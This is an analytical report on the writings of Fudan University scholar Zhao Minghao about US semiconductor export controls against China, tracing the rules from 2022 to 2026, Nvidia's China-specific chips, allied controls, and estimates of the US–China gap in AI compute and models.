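# Zhao Minghao on US semiconductor export controls against China

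## Who Zhao Minghao is, what he has written on chips, and what the US rules do

Since October 2022 the United States has required anyone selling China the most advanced computer chips, or the machines that make them, to get a licence, which for years it usually refused. Zhao Minghao (赵明昊), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written about these export controls for both Chinese scholars and foreign readers. He set out his view most fully in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (2023), an article whose English title is "US Chip Containment against China from a Geo-Technological Perspective". He uses "chip containment" (芯片遏压) to mean the whole American effort, which consists of export controls, subsidies for factories in the United States, investment screening and arrangements with allies. US policy has changed direction more than once since he wrote the article, so the dates of his texts matter.

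Zhao is deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies and a non-resident fellow at CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens* (2024) lists him as a senior research fellow at Peking University, where he took his doctorate. Before he joined Fudan in 2019, he worked at a think tank of the Communist Party's International Department. According to his CISS profile, the Chinese government frequently consults him, his policy reports have reached the top leadership, and he has led research projects commissioned by bodies including the Foreign Ministry, the state planning agency and the Academy of Military Sciences. This is decent evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, since the profile does not identify the reports or what became of them. It also does not make his writing on chips a statement of government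 policy. Someone with this career is unlikely to publish far outside what officials will tolerate, and he may know more than he publishes. His published work relies on open sources, and the footnotes of the 2023 article mostly cite White House and Commerce Department documents, American think tanks and the English-language press.

### His writings on chips

Zhao's scholarly articles appear in Chinese journals. His commentaries for foreign readers appear mostly on China-US Focus, a website of the China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong, which he serves as a supervisor. The texts that bear on chips are these:

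- 2021, scholarly: 统合性压制 (roughly, "integrated suppression"), in the *Pacific Journal* (太平洋学报), on the new state of US technology competition with China.
- 21 October 2022, commentary: *How the U.S. Plans to Deal with China* (2022), on the Biden administration's National Security Strategy. It came out two weeks after the first large round of controls, yet Zhao does not mention them. Chips come up once, in a remark on supply chains.
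- 13 July 2023, commentary: *A Distinction with Little Difference* (2023), on whether "de-risking" economic ties with China differs in practice from "decoupling". Here he does discuss what he calls the chip ban.
- 2023, scholarly: the article on chip containment, in issue 5 of *International Studies* (国际问题研究). It runs to 27 pages and is the only text on this list with chips as its whole subject. Geo-technology, the frame in its title, is the study of how technology and great-power rivalry shape each other.
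- 29 February 2024, commentary: the "Tech Lens" essay. Most of it condenses the first part of the 2023 article into English, down to the same examples and quotations, so it is poor evidence of any new thinking.
- 13 January 2025, commentary: *Dealing with the New Technology-Security Complex* (2025), on the ties between American technology companies and security agencies. Zhao treated the same theme for scholars in *Technology Hawks, National Security and the U.S. Strategic Competition against China* (2025) and for newspaper readers in *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (2025), a piece for *China Daily*.
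- 2026, scholarly: *Geopolitical Rivalry, Technological Competition, and the Renewal of U.S. Military-Industrial Complex* (2026) and *Low-Cost Hegemony* (2026). The second is about the National Security Strategy that the Trump administration released in December 2025.

After 2023, Zhao turned from chips to the people and institutions behind American technology policy. His detailed reading of the controls comes from essentially one source, which is three years old.

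### How chips are made, and who makes them

Engineers design a chip's circuits, which may contain billions of transistors, with specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA). A factory, or "fab", then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon. Machines deposit thin layers of material, project the circuit pattern on to them with light (lithography), and etch away what the pattern does not protect, repeating these steps many times. Other plants then cut the disc into separate chips, test them, and package them with the connections they need to work inside a device. The industry labels its manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits.

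Few companies do all of this. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips and owns no fabs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes chips that other companies design. Zhao says American firms handed manufacturing to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because of the labour it takes and the cost of land and water. Labour explains packaging better than it explains modern fabs, which are expensive to build. Zhao himself cites a figure of 15 to 20 billion dollars for a plant that makes 5-nanometre chips. The United States kept design, most of the core intellectual property, and key parts of the manufacturing equipment. It is weak in fabs, and Zhao reports an estimate by two US government departments that 90% of the country's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

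The allies supply much of what the United States lacks. South Korean firms hold about 70% of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Japan is strong in equipment and special materials, and the Dutch company ASML is a leading maker of lithography machines. Southeast Asia does 27% of the world's chip testing and packaging.

Zhao writes that mainland China depends heavily on imports of chipmaking equipment and its components, advanced chips and special materials, and is far from self-sufficient in EDA software. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, ranked only 25th in the world in 2021. China is in a better position in mature chips, which go into cars and appliances, and Zhao thought the pandemic-era shortages might even have helped it there. Some of the production in China is also foreign, and Asia Society notes that South Korea's SK companies do part of the memory manufacturing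 there.

Zhao cites a *Forbes* column that gives US companies 47% of the 2020 chip market, South Korean companies 19%, Japanese and European companies 10% each, Taiwanese companies 6% and mainland Chinese companies 5%. These figures are now out of date. They count chips by the home country of the company that sells them, so a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes counts as American, which is why Taiwan's share looks so small. Elsewhere in the article, Zhao puts Taiwan's share of world output below 10 nanometres at 92%. He also credits South Korean firms with 37% of capacity at 10 nanometres and below, and it is hard to see how both numbers can be right.

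The controls reach beyond the United States because hardly any chip factory works without American tools, parts or software, and the US claims legal authority over many foreign goods that depend on them. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai may need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced two rules that set new requirements for chips, tools and people. The rules were meant to make it harder for China to buy or make certain advanced chips that have military uses, according to the bureau's summary, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes in *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*.

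The rules stopped the American companies Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI processors, as CSIS explains in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. They covered processors that had both great computing power and a fast connection to other chips. Both matter for AI because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The rules also required licences for many kinds of equipment that fabs use to make advanced chips.

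The provision on people applied to "US persons", which includes American citizens and green card holders wherever they work. It required them to get a licence from the Commerce Department before helping to develop or produce chips at certain Chinese fabs, chiefly those capable of advanced production. An American engineer at a plant for older chips could generally carry on, so Zhao goes too far in describing the provision as a ban on giving the Chinese chip industry any support at all. The provision was still unusual. RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that controls on people and software could obstruct the flow of ideas and slow innovation in China. Foreign companies with plants in China got gentler treatment, and Zhao notes that Samsung and TSMC received one-year exemptions.

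Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 processor with a slower connection to other chips, which put it just below the limit. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to prevent this. The law firm Simpson Thacher explained in *美国对中国半导体出口管制全面升级* (2023) that processing performance alone would now bring a chip under control, and it expected the change to catch both the A800 and the H800, a later chip for China. The update also extended the restrictions to more countries, covered the workaround of building data centres outside China, and put two Chinese chip designers and their affiliates on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The rules took effect on 17 November, but the government applied the requirements to some Nvidia products at once, as the company disclosed in a filing that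 Simpson Thacher cites in *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023). Simpson Thacher called the changes a comprehensive upgrade, while CSIS concluded in *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* that the original intention stood and the new rules mainly closed loopholes.

Zhao wrote his 2023 article before this update. The latest dated source in his footnotes is from 12 July 2023, and he refers to October of that year as still to come. He expected, based on a *Financial Times* report, that the Commerce Department would tighten the 2022 rules because it was concerned that China would "stack" weaker chips to make up for those it could not buy. In the July essay he predicted more specifically that the administration would extend the controls to chips like the A800, which it did three months later.

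Zhao appears to have published no comment on the update as issued. His November 2023 essay for China-US Focus was about a possible meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. None of the essays the site lists under his name from January 2024 to October 2025 is about the update, and he does not mention it in the "Tech Lens" essay, which came four months after the update.

The next large revision came on 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy. It also covered two dozen more types of chipmaking tool and placed 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

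By then Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, with too little processing power to fall under the 2023 limits but with fast memory, which helps in running trained AI models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and sales stopped. In July the administration reversed itself and promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) recounts how, during that year, the two governments imposed trade and technology restrictions on each other and then bargained them away. By the end of the year Washington was holding back new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce.

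On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is much stronger than the H20 and far exceeds the 2023 limits. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department formalised the change on 13 January 2026, moving the H200 and comparable AMD chips from a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse licences by default, to case-by-case review. Chinese firms had by then ordered more than two million H200s, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), though delivery also depended on Beijing.

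The new channel was narrow. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary on Trump's visit to China that May, each approved customer could buy at most 75,000 chips, the US government was to receive a share of the revenue, and the chips had to be tested in the United States. Washington had also begun promoting American AI exports to other countries. In March the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer complete AI technology packages abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a two-track policy that combines tiered review of advanced chip exports with active salesmanship.

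Not all Chinese commentators saw this as relief. In August 2026 the news site Guancha.cn interviewed Cai Cuihong, a colleague of Zhao's at Fudan. The introduction to the interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), described nearly a decade in which American pressure had only intensified, and mentioned reports that the Trump administration had considered banning Chinese AI models outright. This account of rising pressure is defensible for the campaign as a whole, since the controls on chipmaking tools were still far wider than in 2022. But it leaves out the H200, an AI chip that China could legally buy only under a US licence. Until January 2026, Washington reviewed applications for that licence with a presumption of denial.

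## What Zhao thinks the United States is trying to do

Zhao thinks Washington wants to do much more than keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. He sees the export controls as part of an effort to stop China's chip industry from advancing, and possibly to set it back, so that China also falls behind in the fields that depend on chips. US officials describe a much narrower purpose. Zhao's argument has several steps, and some have better evidence than others.

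### Geo-technology and the "deeper goal"

Zhao's frame, geo-technology, consists of three claims. The first is that technology largely determines how powerful a state is, so governments build it into their security strategies and try to depend less on rivals for it. His example is the Biden administration's creation of a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. The second is that companies now take part in the rivalry between states, and that government and corporate power are merging. He cites the war in Ukraine, where SpaceX supplied satellite internet and Planet Labs supplied satellite images. The third is that states compete by forming technology alliances, through which they coordinate export controls and investment rules, pay for joint research and try to shape technical standards.

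Little of this is controversial, and Zhao takes a fair amount of it from American writers such as Ian Bremmer and Eric Schmidt. But the frame affects what he finds, because someone who starts out seeing subsidies, companies and alliances as instruments of rivalry will tend to read every American chip measure as aimed at China, including those that also have other purposes.

Zhao's main evidence that American aims had changed is a speech by Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October 2022 rules. Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but that this no longer suited the times. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022,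 *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

Zhao calls this an important change in American strategic thinking. He infers that Washington will put more obstacles in the way of Chinese research, and may even try to "push back" (推回) progress that China has already made. The first inference is reasonable, but the second does not come from the speech. Zhao cites a late October 2022 article in *Foreign Policy* for it. Sullivan came closest when, drawing a lesson from the sanctions on Russia, he said that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities. The United States can also widen its lead by advancing faster, and most of Sullivan's speech was about doing so through public investment, skilled immigrants, and cooperation with allies.

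In the last pages of the 2023 article, Zhao presents as a US goal what he earlier treated as a possibility. He writes that the "deeper goal" of chip containment is to make China's chip technology and industry stagnate or even regress (停滞乃至退化), and thereby to weaken China in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other fields that rely heavily on chips. He gives no source for this claim, which is his own judgment. It is stronger than what he writes in the article's abstract, where he says only that the United States wants to widen the gap and hinder China's development.

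### Chip containment at home and abroad

Zhao divides the American measures into "internal balancing", which in international relations theory means building up one's own strength, and "external balancing", which means using allies.

The first domestic measure is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided 52.7 billion dollars for chip research and manufacturing. Zhao reports that the government planned to cover 5 to 15% of companies' capital spending, hoping to attract 200 to 400 billion dollars of private investment. He counts this as containment partly because of the conditions on the subsidies, which he says ban recipients from doing business in countries such as China. Sullivan described the conditions more narrowly, as a bar on investments in China that would undermine US national security. Zhao also acknowledges that the Biden administration wanted factory jobs for the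 middle class and less dependence on Taiwan. A chip plant in Ohio serves both aims even if China's industry does very well, so calling this part of the policy "containment" stretches the word.

It fits the other two domestic measures better, which are investment screening and the limits Zhao expected on American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing. On screening, he cites a finding from the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, that Chinese buyers accounted for 4% of foreign acquisitions in the United States but 15% of the cases that the government's investment committee reviewed.

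The other measure is export controls. Zhao writes that observers regard the October 2022 rules as a watershed because they combined pressure on products, equipment, raw materials and people. The rules covered materials less directly than the rest, through a control on goods bound for advanced fabs. Zhao cites Gregory Allen of CSIS, and American analysts broadly agreed about the scale of the change. CSIS called the rules a landmark in US-China relations. Its paper *A Seismic Shift* described them as the most expansive export control action in decades and linked them to Sullivan's rejection of the sliding scale.

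Abroad, Zhao sees a "chip alliance" (芯片联盟), his label for a set of overlapping arrangements. He considers the most important to be Chip 4, a forum of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington wanted to use it to get early warning of shortages and share information about stocks, demand and final buyers. The Quad, which links the United States with Japan, India and Australia, started a chip supply chain initiative in September 2021. Washington used the US–EU Trade and Technology Council to coordinate with Europe, where ASML makes its lithography machines. Zhao also includes bilateral agreements with Japan and South Korea and American chip investments in Malaysia and India. He expects all this to produce common export rules, joint research on chips below 2 nanometres, and a supply chain that excludes China.

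Zhao presents much of this as what the United States hopes to achieve, mostly using the verbs "seek", "try" and "want". In a footnote, he cites a *Financial Times* article whose headline is about the United States struggling to mobilise Chip 4. The foreign measures that most directly restricted China came from individual governments. Japan brought in controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment and products in July 2023, and Zhao thought them broad enough to affect some of China's less advanced chips. The Dutch government announced controls in June 2023 on the most advanced deposition machines and some immersion lithography machines. Washington pressed for both sets of controls, but neither required an alliance in the strict sense.

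### "Small yard, high fence" and "de-risking"

The Biden administration described its policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning that it would protect only a few technologies, but strictly. The phrase had circulated in think tanks for years before Sullivan adopted it. On 12 October 2022, five days after the new rules, Sullivan (2022) said in another set of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the administration was putting the idea into practice. He called the chip restrictions "carefully tailored" and justified them on the grounds that such chips are used in mass surveillance and help to develop military systems, including weapons of mass destruction and hypersonic missiles. He said that "chokepoints for foundational technologies" belonged in the yard.

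That definition limits the yard less than it seems to, because a foundational technology is one that many others depend on. Export controls on a short list of chips and machines can therefore affect a large part of an economy.

Zhao writes that the Biden administration pursued a "small yard, high fence" strategy while widening its sanctions and increasing the pressure. He adds that since January 2021, Washington had put more than 200 Chinese companies and research institutions on the Entity List, among them the memory maker YMTC and the AI chip designer Cambricon. He does not analyse the phrase, and leaves readers to notice that a "small yard" does not match such broad sanctions. But in another article from 2023, on how the United States tries to preserve its hegemony, he accurately reports the official meaning, which is that the strategy calls for tailored export controls on technologies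 that can change the military balance.

Zhao adds his own play on the phrase, writing that technology alliances aim at 小院相通、高墙相连, roughly "small yards that open into one another and high walls that join up". The point is a good one, because American controls matter less if a Chinese buyer can go to a Japanese or Dutch supplier. Washington therefore needs its allies to restrict the same things, which makes even narrow controls hard to get around. Zhao doesn't use this image in his 2024 English essay, where he mentions only "so-called small yards with high walls".

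A similar dispute arose in 2023 over "de-risking". Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, said that decoupling from China would be disastrous for both countries. She defined de-risking as diversifying critical supply chains or "taking targeted national security actions", according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Hindu reported that Sullivan made the same distinction in a speech that April.

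In his July 2023 essay, Zhao concedes that de-risking is more moderate than decoupling, and explains it as an attempt to reassure American business and US allies. But he objects that nobody has defined the risk. If national security can cover almost anything, companies cannot tell where the restrictions will end, so they prepare for the worst by splitting off their Chinese operations or building separate supply chains. He predicts "selective decoupling" that will intensify. Shen Yamei, director of American studies at the Foreign Ministry's think tank, took a harder line, telling the Press Herald for *After Yellen visit, China speaks of rainbows but prepares for trade battle* (2023) that the two terms had the same content and that de-risking really meant "de-Sinification".

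Zhao is right about chips and less convincing about trade in general. By the end of 2023, de-risking and decoupling had become much the same thing for an American company selling AI processors to China, but they are very different for one selling soybeans there.

### Do the rules support a narrow aim or a broad one?

The United States argues that the controlled chips have military uses, that the controls are narrow, and that it does not want to hold back China's growth. Yellen said the United States had no wish to "stifle" China, but the Chinese analysts whom Zhou and Cai interviewed for *Risk of US-China decoupling ‘still high’ despite olive branch* were unconvinced.

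The military concern has some evidence behind it. The German broadcaster DW cites a Reuters investigation of tender documents from 2025 and early 2026, which found that four Chinese universities, some with military ties, had bought servers containing restricted American chips. These purchases show that institutions close to the military want the chips, but they are weaker evidence of what the chips do for the military. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society and a partner in a consultancy, doubts that they have done much so far. He argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that no military is known to have gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative AI model, and that Chinese organisations use AI overwhelmingly for civilian purposes.

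The October 2022 rules covered a narrow range of products and left most older chips alone, but their controls on AI processors applied to any customer in China, so a games company needed a licence just as a weapons laboratory did. The controls also applied wherever in the world the processors were made, as Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, pointed out. The US government justifies this breadth by arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to civilian technology, so screening individual buyers would not work. That may be correct, but it means that even a control with a purely military purpose will hold back civilian AI in much the way Zhao describes. The text of the rules therefore doesn't show whether the government cared more about limiting China's armed forces or its civilian AI.

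The thresholds for chipmaking support "push back" better than anything in Sullivan's September speech, though Zhao does not use them to make this argument. The rules treated logic chips as "advanced" from 16 or 14 nanometres down. Triolo says that nobody in the industry considered this advanced in 2022, when the leading manufacturers were at 7 and 5 nanometres. China's SMIC was already past the threshold too, since Zhao himself cites a finding from August 2022 that it had delivered 7-nanometre chips. So Washington was restricting tools and American expertise for a kind of production that China already had. The government's stated aims, as CSIS summarises them, also included limiting China's ability to "develop and maintain" supercomputers, and "maintain" implies supercomputers that China already had. Sheehan (2022), an American analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, took a similar view at the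 time, writing in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to manufacture chips.

Even so, Zhao goes too far in describing the aim as "stagnation or regression" of the whole industry. Chinese fabs could still expand production of mature chips, which make up most of their output, and a government trying to stop the whole industry would be unlikely to have allowed that. For advanced chips, Zhao's description of the aim is close to what the rules would do if they worked.

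Zhao also overstates the rule when he claims that US persons may give the Chinese chip industry no support at all, since it was a licence requirement. But the rule had a wide effect. It was the first time export controls on China had extended to people, as China-US Focus's weekly newsletter (2022) noted, and those affected were cautious. The American Conservative's *Playing for Chips* reported within days that American citizens and green card holders were resigning from Chinese companies or stepping back from their work, and Triolo says American firms pulled their staff out of Chinese fabs.

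### Has the yard grown, and did Trump open the gate?

Zhao's forecasts of further tightening were mostly right for about two years. The October 2023 update restricted the A800, as he had predicted, and the December 2024 revision tightened the controls further. Zhao also reported in 2023 that Washington was considering limits on cloud services, to stop Chinese customers from renting the computing power they could not buy. It is less clear that these limits were imposed. The October 2023 update dealt with a related but different loophole, Chinese companies building data centres abroad.

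Triolo agrees with Zhao that the small yard became a large one. He counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022, and notes that the controls came to cover memory chips and companies far back in the supply chain. But he thinks the yard grew largely through improvisation, whereas Zhao sees a plan. In Triolo's view, officials never properly defined "advanced". They fixed technical limits in a fast-moving industry, saw Nvidia design chips to fit just under them, and moved the limits again. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 is compatible with either explanation. Triolo does think the result looks, from China, like an attempt to slow its economy. He also sees a contradiction in promising a small yard while treating chips, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology all as major national security concerns.

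The Trump administration's chip sales are a harder test for Zhao, because he had said what he expected of Trump. In his January 2025 essay, Zhao describes a "technology-security complex" of security agencies, members of Congress, technology companies, investors and think tanks, with people moving between them. Paul Nakasone, for example, is a former director of the National Security Agency who joined OpenAI's board. Zhao expected these ties to strengthen under Trump. In a journal article from the same year, he concluded that this might increase technological pressure on China, given how many technology executives had supported Trump. This was a common view in China at the time. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Battle lines drawn*, also expected a tougher technology policy.

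The executives did gain influence, but on chips some of them used it to push for looser controls. According to Triolo, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H200. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that Zhao's essay describes as crucial in pressing for containment, also supported the decision. Zhao had treated the merging of state and company power as a force for more restriction, and had not accounted for a company whose main interest was in selling to China.

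The sales can still fit Zhao's account, given the reasons for them. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that they will divert money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones and keep China's leading AI firms reliant on US technology. According to The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026), many Chinese commentators suspected as much and called the offer a trap, while others wondered whether "small yard, high fence" was starting to crumble. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, an interview about the Trump administration's security strategy, Sun said some Chinese scholars think Washington has narrowed the competition to its economic and technological core without giving it up. Zhao appears to have published nothing on the H20 or H200 sales.

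The H200 sales do contradict Zhao's assumption that Washington would hold back China's AI by holding back its chip industry. They give Chinese AI companies more computing power but take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. They also bring back something like the sliding scale, since Triolo reckoned that the H200 was more than 18 months behind the best American chips when Trump approved its sale. By early 2026, Sullivan's demand for the largest possible lead no longer described US policy on AI chips, though it still fairly described policy on the machines that make them.

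## Why Zhao expects the controls to fall short, and what they have done to China's AI

Zhao doubts that Washington can achieve the aims he ascribes to it. He gives four reasons in the last part of his 2023 article: chipmaking in the United States is expensive and politically contested, lost sales will weaken American companies, the policy harms allies, and China will keep advancing anyway. His reliance on Western sources makes the case harder to dismiss as Chinese advocacy, though several of the people he quotes had an interest in selling chips or securing subsidies.

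### What the policy costs the United States

Zhao cites TSMC founder Morris Chang, who said a chip plant costs 50% more in the United States than in Taiwan. Zhao adds that American chip companies will need as many as 300,000 skilled workers by 2030, and that members of Congress will fight over whose districts get the subsidies. Critics such as Senator Bernie Sanders objected that Intel and others had already decided to expand at home and did not need public money. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution was unsure whether the industrial strategy would last.

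All of this concerns subsidies and has little bearing on the export controls, which rely on machines and designs that American and allied companies already have. Even if Intel never finished its Ohio plant, SMIC would still be unable to buy the best lithography machines.

The argument about lost sales does concern the controls, because American chip companies pay for research out of revenue, much of it from China. Zhao cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that US companies would lose 18% of the world market and 37% of their revenue if all sales to Chinese customers were banned. These figures appear to describe the same loss. If American companies lost 37% of their sales to foreign rivals, their 47% share of the market would shrink by about 17 percentage points.

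Zhao also claims that China's demand equals about 75% of world chip output. He gives no source, and the figure does not fit his other numbers. If a complete ban would cost US companies 37% of their revenue, their sales to Chinese customers make up at most about 17% of the world market. Companies from other countries have 53% of the market, so even if they sold every chip to China, the total would be only 70%. Zhao may be counting chips that go into phones and computers that foreign companies assemble in China for export. A ban on Chinese customers would not end those sales, so the 75% figure overstates what US companies could lose.

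Washington never imposed a complete ban, and Nvidia, the company hit hardest by the controls, kept growing. Zhao quotes its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, who said that China brought in 20 to 25% of revenue from the products concerned and that restrictions would permanently deprive American companies of the chance to compete there. The controls did keep Nvidia's best processors out of China, and in 2025 first Washington and then Beijing blocked the H20 as well. Yet *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Nvidia's chief executive expected to make four to five million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2024, and that the company could barely keep up with American demand alone. The Boston Consulting Group's warning therefore doesn't fit Nvidia, which had no chips left over.

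Kress's longer-term worry has held up better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Some Chinese customers may never return to Nvidia. The losses also extend beyond AI chips. In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, a newsletter article that draws on a European Commission study, Klement (2026) writes that US chip exports to China have fallen by 22 to 36% since 2020 and that other countries picked up the business.

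### Whether the allies followed

Zhao's evidence on allies comes mostly from the Netherlands. ASML earned about 15% of its 2021 revenue from customers in China, and its chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that overusing export controls would weaken chipmaking worldwide. Prime Minister Mark Rutte wanted the European Union to have its own China policy. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not simply copy American measures. Zhao adds that France, Germany and South Korea were offering their own subsidies to keep chip companies from leaving for the United States.

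Schreinemacher made her remark in November 2022, seven months before her government announced its own controls. Zhao points out that those controls excluded some immersion lithography machines, and that Washington planned to extend the waivers for Samsung and TSMC. He cites market analysts who took the waivers as a sign of how hard it is to cut China out of an integrated industry. They have a point, but the waivers were an American concession that kept foreign-owned factories in China running and did not help SMIC.

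The allies did follow the US on the machines that matter most for AI chips. China has been unable to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, since 2019. Clague (2026), in *Are US export controls on tech failing?*, an essay for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, adds that US trade agreements with Southeast Asian countries now bind them to mirror American controls. Zhao's account holds up for less advanced machines. When a Chinese publication translated Clague's essay in August 2026, its editors mentioned press reports that Washington was planning to force the Dutch to stop selling China almost every kind of chipmaking machine. The Dutch were evidently still selling China a lot of this equipment after three years of pressure.

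### "Slow but not stop"

Zhao's last argument matters most for AI. Citing an article from *Foreign Affairs*, he reports observers' view that the American measures can slow but not completely stop China's development, and may backfire. He does not try to measure the delay.

Zhao's main example is SMIC's 7-nanometre chip, which the research firm TechInsights judged in August 2022 to be two generations beyond the company's 14-nanometre process. SMIC made it without EUV machines. A factory can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production, raises costs and makes errors more likely.

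SMIC succeeded without EUV machines, but the October 2022 rules came more than a month later, so its success is not evidence about them. Zhao also cites a warning from Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, that America was losing the chip competition. That warning also predates the rules, since they wrote it in June 2022, when Congress was still debating the subsidies. Better evidence came after Zhao had finished the article. Klement notes that within a year of the 2022 measures, Huawei presented a phone with the kind of technology the measures should have kept from it. According to DW, China's 7-nanometre-class processors now power Huawei's latest phones and are comparable to those TSMC released in 2018.

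On AI, Zhao relies on a May 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese companies were looking for ways to build leading AI systems with fewer or weaker chips, and were trying to combine different types of chip. If the research succeeded, he writes, it would help them cope with future sanctions. He says little else about how the controls affect Chinese AI. He treats AI as one of several fields that Washington can weaken through chips, and gives no figures for China's compute and no comparison of models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by contrast, argues that the controls are mainly about AI, and that chips matter because training takes so many of them, about 25,000 processors for GPT-4 and perhaps millions by 2030.

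Many Americans would also accept that controls can "slow but not stop" China. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, writes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership. The claim would be true whether the delay was three months or ten years, so testing Zhao's view requires estimating how long the delay is.

### The gap in compute

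The delay is long for chips. McGuire compares the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes each year with that of the chips made by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. On assumptions generous to Huawei, its total is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On his central assumptions, which halve Huawei's production, the share is under 3% and falls to 1%. Huawei is making more chips, but its share shrinks because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the quality of its own.

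McGuire has a stake in the debate, since he told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that he had worked on US export control policy at the White House, and his analysis argues for keeping the controls. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reaches a similar result from its own model of Huawei's memory supply. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, the same number as in McGuire's generous case, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, in computing power. Nvidia's 2026 production equals 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's.

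The controls explain much of this. Without EUV machines, SMIC will be limited to roughly 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area. For now, high-bandwidth memory is an even tighter constraint, because Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity and the United States has restricted foreign supplies since December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. But SMIC was already well behind TSMC before October 2022, so the controls did not create the whole gap.

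Huawei's output is also an imperfect measure of China's compute. It leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Nvidia's output, meanwhile, goes to customers all over the world. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It puts the American advantage in 2027 at six or seven to one if Washington does not tighten its controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculated a much higher ratio between Nvidia and Huawei for 2026, about 25 to one.

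In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The estimate indicates how large a training run a Chinese company could carry out in one place on domestic hardware, though a single site is a poor guide to the country's total compute.

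### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese AI models are much less far behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States kept a large lead in compute. But China's best models, most of which anyone can download, were still some months behind in late 2026. Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) that the lag could reach nine months.

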